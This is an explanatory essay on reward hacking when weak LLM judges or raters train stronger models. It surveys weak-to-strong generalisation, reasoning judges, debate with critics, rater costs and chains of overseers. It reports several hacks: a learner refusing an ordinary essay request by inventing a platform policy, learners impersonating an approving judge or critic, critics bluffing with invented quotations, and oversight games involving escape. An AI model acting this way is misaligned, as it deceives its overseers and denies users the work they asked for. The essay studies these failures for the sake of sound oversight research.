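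Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it either, because pressure on the answer may spill over into the reasoning. In one test from *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its output and checked whether the word also became rarer in its reasoning.

So a weak rater can't simply rely on reading the learner's reasoning. If the reasoning affects the reward, training will optimise it like any other output, and the rater may lose the advantage of seeing it once the learner is capable enough for that advantage to matter.

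### Students that outperform their teachers

Another line of research seems to show directly that a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had small language models such as GPT-2 supervise much larger ones such as GPT-4. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and largely follows it. Researchers fine-tune the weak model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. They then fine-tune the strong model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. In the OpenAI work, the strong model ended up more accurate than the weak model, but less accurate than the same strong model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

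This probably happens because the strong model already understands the task well from its earlier training and uses the labels mainly to identify which task the trainers mean. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can easily learn, the student learns the intended rule and avoids many of the mistakes.

Charikar and colleagues worked out a simple mathematical case in 2024. Suppose that fine-tuning can reach any point in a convex set of functions (one that contains every average of its members), that the correct function is in the set, and that the student is the member closest to the teacher's labels in squared error. Then

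$$\text{error of student} \le \text{error of teacher} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. With a teacher's error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student improves on the teacher to the extent that it fails to copy it.

Reinforcement learning against the weak model would put the student in a different position. With w(x) for the teacher's label, ℓ for the penalty for disagreeing with it, and D for the fixed set of examples, the two objectives are

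$$\min_f \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), w(x))\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

In imitation, the teacher labels examples that the student didn't choose, and a wrong label affects the student about as much as a correct one. In reinforcement learning, the learner produces the outputs, and it gets more reward by producing those that the rater overrates. Finding one mistake that brings a high reward is enough. The result of Burns and colleagues is therefore evidence about offline supervision. It shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a strong model already has, which could help developers build better raters, but it doesn't test whether a weak rater's scores stay reliable when a learner is trained to maximize them.

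Yang and colleagues addressed that question more directly by giving the student an incentive to depart from its teacher. They used a weak model to teach a stronger one to prefer harmless answers. In some runs, they also rewarded the student whenever it predicted that the harmful answer was better. In others, they also trained it on examples of helpful behaviour, which can conflict with harmlessness. They then examined the cases that the student got right without the conflict but wrong with it.

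They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it was at least 75 per cent confident of the right answer. Their "deception score" is the share of the new mistakes that fell in cases the strong model knew and the weak one didn't. Such mistakes occurred in almost all their experiments, and the score rose as the capability gap widened. Having the weak model teach an intermediate model, which then taught the strong one, helped a little.

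The word "deception" overstates the evidence, because the score measures where mistakes fall but not why they happen. Part of the trend could also arise because the critical group grows as the student knows more. If the weak model doesn't know 40 per cent of the cases, a student that knows half of those has 20 per cent of all cases in the critical group, and one that knows nine tenths has 36 per cent. Mistakes spread evenly over all the cases would then give the second student a higher score with no change in its behaviour. Even so, a teacher can't correct mistakes that it doesn't recognise, and a wider gap between teacher and student allows more of them, whatever their cause.

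## Giving a weak rater reasoning, critics and debate

With help, a rater may recognise mistakes it would otherwise miss. It can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, or read a critic's objections to the answer it is scoring. If the help is good enough, the rater only has to be able to use it, and doesn't need to be much smarter than the learner.

### Reasoning judges and the invented policy

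Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that only give a score. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b (about 120 billion parameters), scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained by reinforcement learning to match its scores. The researchers used these judges to train learners with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

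With non-reasoning judges, the learners' rewards climbed almost to the maximum, but their gold scores eventually fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter one didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising too, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. By gold scores alone, the measure used in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this would count as training without reward hacking.

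One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. A Llama learner with 8 billion parameters refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a line announcing the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge treated the policy as real and gave the answer the top score. The learner used this strategy in all 100 answers the researchers inspected.

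This learner had never trained against gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The learner scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and not far below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. Another learner, trained by a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost level with o3's 86.8. A judge can therefore be far larger than the learner and still give top marks to a useless answer.

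How well a judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict what happened in training:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Learners' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | Rise |
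| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | Rise |

(Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.)

Gold scores rose only for learners trained with two of the judges, both of which had imitated the gold judge's reasoning. These two may have inherited the gold judge's blind spots, so tricks that fooled them also fooled it. The other learners found tricks that worked on their own judge but not on the gold judge. If the two judges did inherit those blind spots, the rising gold scores are poor evidence that reasoning made the judges harder to hack.

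Longer reasoning seemed to slow the learners down. When an 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned for about 43 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, learners reached high rewards sooner and hacked it more severely than when it reasoned for about 200. The strongest version of the judge used about 980 tokens per answer. Running the reasoning judges took as many processors as training the learners.

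### A critic with the learner's own weights

A judge that reasons alone has to find every flaw itself. In debate, another model looks for flaws, and the judge decides whether its objections are right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in 2018. Some early experiments, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), gave debaters fixed sides on multiple-choice reading questions, so they had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This setup tests whether debate helps a judge choose between two answers, but not whether a learner comes to write better ones.

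Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The learner was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to reward the learner. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems itself. The learner started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

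For each problem, the learner writes a solution. The same model, with different instructions, then acts as a critic and writes a short objection. The judge reads both and decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, and the share of verdicts that accept the answer is r. The two roles earn

$$R_{\text{solver}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r$$

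If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solution earns 0.75 and the critique earns 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so whatever one role gains, the other loses. The critic therefore has an incentive to expose any trick that gets a wrong answer past the judge.

Write J(x, y, c) for the share of verdicts that accept answer y to problem x after critique c. In the ideal case, training looks for

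$$\max_y \min_c J(x,y,c)$$

When a critic is added, the learner needs an answer that the judge still accepts after reading the most damaging critique the critic can write.

The critic gets stronger as the learner does because both roles use the same weights and every update trains both. As the model gets better at mathematics, it can use that skill both to solve problems and to find errors. The critic also practises on the learner's latest solutions, so it can learn to attack a new trick soon after it appears. The judge stays weak, but the judge and critic together can become a stronger rater.

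In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something counteracts it. They are more pessimistic about smart raters than Dearnaley, who thought a much smarter rater would be enough. But their view doesn't lead to his conclusion, because a critic, rather than a more intelligent rater, could counteract the hacking.

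After training, the developers keep only the first solution and discard the rest of the debate. The critic can therefore exaggerate or lie without making that solution worse, as long as its attacks push the learner towards correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth.

### What the critic changed

These were the highest accuracies on held-out problems:

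| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate gained 2.1 points over the judge alone, and true answers gained 4.7, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. That percentage is rough because it relies on a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent chance that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but say this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

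They put more weight on what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps. In most work that needs an LLM judge, developers have no true answers to measure accuracy against, so they could easily train past the peak without noticing.

To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

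$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is its false-positive rate. Of all answers, p is the share that are correct and q is the share that the judge accepts. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.74. If the learner then becomes more persuasive without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 69 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.93, but the MCC drops to 0.33.

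In the actual runs, the MCC fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with the critic. The learner without a critic began writing passages that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. These passages appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

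In one problem from these runs, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top of a pile. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the learner has to work out how many typing orders are possible after lunch. It answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still in the pile, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct total is 704. The learner followed its mistake with a long passage in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge called the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

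In a debate about a different problem, the learner looked for the smallest value of an expression and assumed that one quantity could reach a certain limit. The critic pointed out that an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution at this limit. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer. A weak judge might have missed this error on its own, but it could check the error once the critic named it.

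Other kinds of help did worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the learner hacked the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the learner set out its work in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train with the learner were no better than no critic.

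Hacking may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues used a fifth as many training problems, the learner rewarded for correct answers lost more of its performance on new problems than the learner rewarded by the judge. They suggest that the same judge errors recur across many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, training on a few tasks with a weak judge could teach a model tricks that it then uses on many others.

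### Weaker judges and critics that bluff

Debate gives the critic a reason to hack the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew long, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer arguments. The learner's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer critiques. Training was stable at all three limits, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. A word limit that stops bluffing can also block useful objections, because it makes subtle errors harder to explain.

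Another test used a weaker judge, with its reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the learner hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the learner write a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the learner was nearly as accurate as it was with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, whose reliability was already stable.

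The arguments in the weakened judge's debates were often bad. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the learner had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. The learner's rebuttals used similar tactics and accused the critic in turn. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, and the learner's first solutions improved.

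Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The learner's accuracy rose there too, but the critics increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The learner was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already solve most of the problems. Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues believe was meant to leave it room to improve.

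Training compares answers to the same problem, so a learner can improve even as the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic invents flaws so convincingly that the judge accepts only 20 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Correct answers still get more reward on average, so training still favours them. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, all answers get the same reward and the learner can no longer learn from them.

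Another experiment suggests that the judge may limit debate more than the critic does. The researchers trained only the critic, using true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too hard to change.

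Kenton and colleagues name several limits. They tested only mathematics, where a mistake is often a definite step that a critic can point to. On subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. The judge and learner were also related models with similar training, so a judge overseeing a very different system might fail in other ways. Debate was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only about half of each batch trained the learner to write solutions. The two roles may interfere because they share weights, but separate models would need twice the memory.

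### When a judge benefits from a critic

Debate without training shows more clearly what a judge needs to use a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote an answer and the weaker one judged it. In the debate condition, the stronger model also acted as a critic, which was free to agree with the answer. In the comparison condition, the stronger model only defended its answer.

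The measure was macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and wrong answers and then averages the two, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The table also shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had checked the answer for itself instead of summarising what the debaters claimed:

| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
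|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | None detected | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | None detected | 67% | 53% |

(The range for the third pair covers two versions of the judge's instructions.)

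In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These judges' false-positive rates fell by 7.3 to 10 points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was barely better or slightly worse than the judge, and the judge checked less when given a critique. All the stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone didn't guarantee a gain.

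These results are evidence against the idea that a rater must be more capable than the learner. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 63 per cent for the model it judged, yet a critic helped it a great deal. The gpt-oss judge was much closer in ability to the model it was paired with, and a critic didn't help it. A wide gap may even help, because the critic is then more likely to know something that the judge doesn't. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), describes the condition for such help as a minimum level of capability for the judge. The judge would have to reach that level, but it wouldn't have to stay ahead of the learner as the learner improves.

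With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability, and they call their explanation a hypothesis. They also didn't train any learner, so none could search for answers that survive criticism.

The research group Arcadia Alignment came a step closer to training by using best-of-n sampling. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The researchers could then select more strongly among the solutions, the critiques or both, and see how accurate the chosen solutions were.

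On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques instead of random ones had no significant further benefit. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that the critic has to train with the learner, but selecting from a few dozen solutions applies much less optimization pressure than long training. Arcadia Alignment says that a better critic might matter only once the learner starts exploiting an ordinary one. DeepMind's tests of fixed critics were also preliminary, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic and how much from simply having one.

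Rebuttals also vary in how much they help. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Google DeepMind found that a rebuttal helped only the weakened judge. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, rebuttals made the chosen solutions more accurate for programming and puzzles but less accurate for formal proofs. Developers would therefore have to test the format for each kind of task, which is difficult when they have no correct answers to compare with.

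### What debate would need to replace a much smarter rater

Let V(y) be the share of verdicts that accept answer y after the strongest critique that the critic can find. Debate would reliably favour correct answers over wrong ones if, for every problem,

$$\min_{y\ \text{correct}} V(y) \;>\; \max_{y\ \text{wrong}} V(y)$$

where y ranges over the answers that the learner can reach. This condition doesn't require the judge to be smarter than the learner. It requires the critic to find an objection to every wrong answer that the judge can confirm, and the judge to reject false objections to correct ones.

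Both requirements could become harder to meet as the learner improves. A stronger learner can write mistakes that take longer to explain, which raises V for wrong answers. A stronger critic can bluff more convincingly, which lowers V for correct ones. Sharing weights gives the learner and critic similar knowledge but doesn't make their jobs equally hard. For example, planting a password-triggered fault in a large program is easier than finding it. In Google DeepMind's experiment, though, the critic had the advantage because it could read the solution first and tailor its attack.

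Some correct answers also have no short defence. In the Arbital example of pictures with hidden messages, a critic could falsely claim to see a message in a clean picture, and the learner couldn't easily refute it, so the judge would have to put the burden of proof on the critic. When the dispute is about taste, or about what a user really wanted, both sides may lack evidence that the judge can check.

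Finally, both roles must try to win. The constant-sum reward trains them to oppose each other, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They intend debate for models that do not yet do this. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by instructing the learner to give wrong answers and, in some runs, the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training overrode the learner's instructions, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. In the runs with a misleading critic, the judge remained less reliable and the critic never stopped inventing errors.

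None of these experiments trains a learner far beyond its judge. In Google DeepMind's study, the learner peaked at 74.7 per cent on a set of problems, and the judge could solve 66.7 per cent of them. Elasky and colleagues had a much wider gap, 63 per cent against 13, but did no training. A gap like DeepMind's may be realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect, but it provides little evidence about how weak a judge can be before a critic stops helping.

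## Whether a much smarter rater can exist for a frontier learner

Developers would have less need for critics and debate if they could use a rater far more capable than the learner. Premise 3 is that no such rater exists for a frontier learner. If "smarter" means generally more able, this is true almost by definition for the most capable system in the world, because any model that clearly beat it would take its place. But few training runs produce that system. Developers also train smaller, cheaper models, and even a run that ends with the world's best model starts with a weaker one.

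### Where a developer could look for a rater

The obvious candidates for a much smarter rater are the developer's previous model, a copy of the learner, a larger unreleased model, and a smaller model with more time to think. A candidate satisfies premise 2 only if it is still much smarter than the learner at the end of the run, when the learner is at its best.

The previous model will usually not be much smarter than a frontier learner throughout training. It may start ahead because it has finished its own training. But if it solves 70 per cent of a set of problems while the learner improves from 60 to 80 per cent, its 10-point lead becomes a 10-point deficit. The learner in Google DeepMind's debate experiment overtook its judge in the same way.

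The choice of training problems can make this worse. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes keeping mathematics and science problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved. Without reference answers, GLM-4.7 would probably have been a poor judge of answers to these problems. The developers also required that the problems be solvable by stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so smarter models existed for this learner, but they belonged to other companies.

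A rater copied from the learner starts out equally capable. It falls behind as the learner improves if the developer freezes it, and it keeps up but never gets ahead if it updates with the learner. DeepSeek chose a rater that updates with the learner for tasks that are hard to verify. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a learner that scores answers against rubrics itself, with reinforcement learning improving both its judging and its writing. The report calls the scoring highly robust, but its description of the method includes no test against answers that training has selected to fool the rater. Using one network for both jobs also adds a risk, because an update that changes what the model writes can also change how it scores.

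A larger unreleased model could have a real lead, though perhaps an uneven one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as its V4-Flash, and the company pre-trained both on about the same amount of text. These were some of their scores before any further training:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 57.4 | 64.5 |
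| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | 93.6 | 90.9 |

If V4-Pro rated V4-Flash, it might catch many invented facts but be little help with school mathematics. Size alone doesn't guarantee a lead. V4-Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as DeepSeek's older V3.2, but beat it on most of the tests in the report.

A model that the public can't use isn't necessarily larger or smarter than one it can. Anthropic limits direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. When the learner is a developer's largest model, the developer has no larger model to rate it with.

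A smaller model with more thinking time can outperform the learner on problems where extra steps help, such as checking a long calculation. Extra time won't give it facts it never learned. The learner can also learn to reason for longer, so the rater may need more and more thinking time to keep its lead.

In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk about aligning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, Brown and McAleer disagree about how well a small model can monitor a more capable one. McAleer expects capable learners eventually to outsmart the simpler models that monitor them. Brown considers this a valid concern but thinks a weaker monitor can still work, because monitoring is the easier task. McAleer proposes training the grader on outputs that fool it, as Tamber and colleagues did with reward models. This requires tasks where the developer knows the truth, and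 according to the talk, the grader might not stay robust on other tasks.

### What a much larger rater would cost

Whether a smarter rater can exist is a separate question from how much compute it would take. A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, since each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Learning from that token takes about 6N, because it also requires a backward pass through the network. A learner that writes an answer and then learns from it therefore needs about 8N operations per token.

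A rater of the same size adds 2N for reading each token, which makes 10N in total. One ten times as large adds 20N, for a total of 28N, or 2.8 times as much. If the rater also writes one token of reasoning for every token it reads, its share doubles:

| Rater's size | Total if it only reads | Total if it also reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the learner's | 8.2N | 8.4N |
| Same as the learner's | 10N | 12N |
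| Ten times the learner's | 28N | 48N |

With the 20N of compute that the largest rater uses to read each token, the smallest could read that token and write 99 tokens of reasoning. For a 1,000-token answer, that would be about 99,000 tokens of reasoning.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which affects how much compute a larger rater adds. V4-Flash uses 13 billion per token and V4-Pro uses 49 billion. If V4-Pro scored V4-Flash's outputs, training would need about 55 per cent more operations than if V4-Flash scored them itself.

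The number of operations a rater performs doesn't directly measure how long it takes or how much money it costs. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, so written reasoning takes longer than its operation count suggests. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models to carry out multi-step tasks, names computing rewards with language models as a primary bottleneck.

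Using a large rater can still take far less computation than training one. By the same arithmetic, pre-training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations. Using it to read a trillion tokens of a learner's output would take about 1 per cent of that. A developer that already owns a larger model therefore probably has enough computing power to use it as a rater.

Developers can also use the expensive models less. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that moderately sized raters often struggled with complicated rubrics. Several frontier models scored sample answers, and a smaller rater learned to match their median score on each criterion. The frontier models only had to score the examples once, but the smaller rater can inherit errors that most of the frontier models share.

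### What else a much smarter model could do

A developer with a much smarter model that it trusts could deploy that model. If the model is too expensive to run for every customer, the developer could train the learner to imitate it. So even if premise 3 is false, having the smarter model rate the learner for reinforcement learning may not be its best use.

Imitation also avoids reward hacking in the sense used here. Write π_T(y|x) for the probability that the smarter model, now the teacher, gives answer y to prompt x. One common way to imitate it is to minimise the divergence

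$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

This is smallest when the learner behaves exactly like the teacher. The tilting formula gives the same result if the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

A learner that fully optimises this reward behaves like the teacher, so if the teacher gives a certain bad answer 1 time in 10,000, the learner does too. If the developer instead used the teacher as a judge, and it overrated that answer by 10 points, the answer could come to make up most of the learner's outputs, as in the earlier example.

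*GLM-5* describes a version of imitation in which the learner writes the answers and is trained on a score for each token. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the learner's. A token scores +0.69 if the teacher gives it a probability of 0.6 and the learner gives it 0.3, and −1.39 if the teacher gives it 0.1 and the learner gives it 0.4. Because every token gets its own score, the learner needs only one answer per prompt, compared with the 32 that the developers used when training it on reasoning problems.

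But someone has to train the teachers first. DeepSeek's earlier models went through a stage of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task together. DeepSeek replaced that stage with one in which the model imitates more than ten specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning in its own field. GLM-5's developers used checkpoints from its own earlier training stages as teachers, to recover skills that later training had eroded. In both cases, imitation combined skills that reinforcement learning had already produced.

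Reinforcement learning is still worth doing when the smarter model can recognise better work than it can produce. Imitating that model would leave the learner at about the same level, but training on its scores might take the learner further. Reinforcement learning also makes sense when the learner is too small to copy everything the smarter model does and only needs to be good at one task, or when the developer can get scores from another company's model but can't deploy or copy it. Tests and proof checkers can also reward work beyond the smarter model's ability.

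If premise 2 were true and only a much smarter rater would do, reinforcement learning would be available mainly to developers who could often use imitation instead. Developers couldn't use it to push the best model further, because no teacher exists for that model.

### Chains of overseers

A single rater far ahead of the final learner may not be necessary. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such chains would succeed in four games. In each game, one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, Houdini.

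They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. People would prefer a model with a 400-point lead about 91 per cent of the time. They assumed that skill at a game is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line with general ability once it can play, and levels off when more intelligence no longer helps. For the chain estimates, they assumed that skill never levels off.

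Every link in a chain has to hold, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each link. In the simplest case, one extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Write Δ for the total gap in general ability, n for the number of links, and A for the Guard's advantage when both sides have equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

$$P(n) = \left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

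Chains help when overseeing is easier than evading oversight. With Δ and A both at 400, direct oversight succeeds 50 per cent of the time, a chain of two links 58 per cent, and a chain of three 56 per cent. If Δ is still 400 but the Guard has no advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time and a chain of two links 6 per cent.

With the best number of links, these were the estimates for a 400-point gap:

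| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program with a planted fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge picking sides at random would be right half the time. The figures are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart. The researchers found that success would fall further with stronger systems.

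The low figure for Backdoor Code also needs careful interpretation. More capable models did much better as Houdini because they more often wrote a planted fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder for the Guard to spot than those written by less capable models.

In these games, the researchers told the models which role to play and did not update their weights. A learner that is rewarded for successful tricks during training could become much better at evading a rater than a model that is only told to evade it, so the estimates look optimistic. But a game counts one loss as a complete failure, whereas in training a rater can misjudge many answers and still teach the learner something, and developers can stop a run to repair it. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often reinforcement learning would work.

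A gap of 400 points is also large for one generation of models. In the ratings that Engels and colleagues used, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 85 points above Gemini 1.5 Flash, which means people would prefer the newer model about 62 per cent of the time. A developer who uses its previous model to rate the next one would face a gap closer to 85 points. The chain results matter more for the longer term, because a model that evades its overseer may oversee the next model.

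### What frontier developers do

Frontier developers use reinforcement learning with automated raters even though they have no much smarter model to act as the rater. OpenAI says it monitors its "frontier RL training runs", and Redwood Research says OpenAI's graders include LLM judges whose scores contribute to the reward. In August 2026, OpenAI temporarily paused its largest planned run of this kind. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* links the pause to stronger safeguards after an unreleased model reached external systems during testing. The concern was containing the model, and the article doesn't suggest that OpenAI lacked a good enough rater.

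This is strong evidence against the claim that such training is impractical in the ordinary sense. It is weaker evidence against Dearnaley's concern about alignment, because a developer can get a very useful model from a run that also rewarded some bad behaviour. It also matters how much of the reward comes from judgement rather than from checks that are hard to fool.

Three Chinese developers have published the general mix. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is the report on the third model in this table:

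| Model | Rewards from rules or tests | Rewards from other models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that are easy to verify | Tasks that are hard to verify, which the learner scores itself |
| GLM-5 | Whatever fixed rules can express | Reward models and LLM judges for general tasks, and judge models for some reasoning problems |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Logic, instruction-following and code | Science and mathematics answers, open-ended replies and research reports |

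None of the three reports describes a much smarter model that scores the learner throughout training. Step 3.5 Flash's rater for open-ended replies began as a copy of the developer's own model, taken after that model's first round of fine-tuning. It reasons about the learner's reply and a fixed reference reply, then estimates the probability that the learner's is better. For science and mathematics, over 450 training steps, checking answers with a model gave results 2 per cent better on average than checking them with a simple answer-matching program.

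*GLM-5* explains why its developers combined rules, reward models and LLM judges. Rules are precise but can't express everything that matters. Reward models give steady scores efficiently but, according to the paper, are more susceptible to reward hacking. LLM judges are less susceptible but give noisier scores. DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models altogether.

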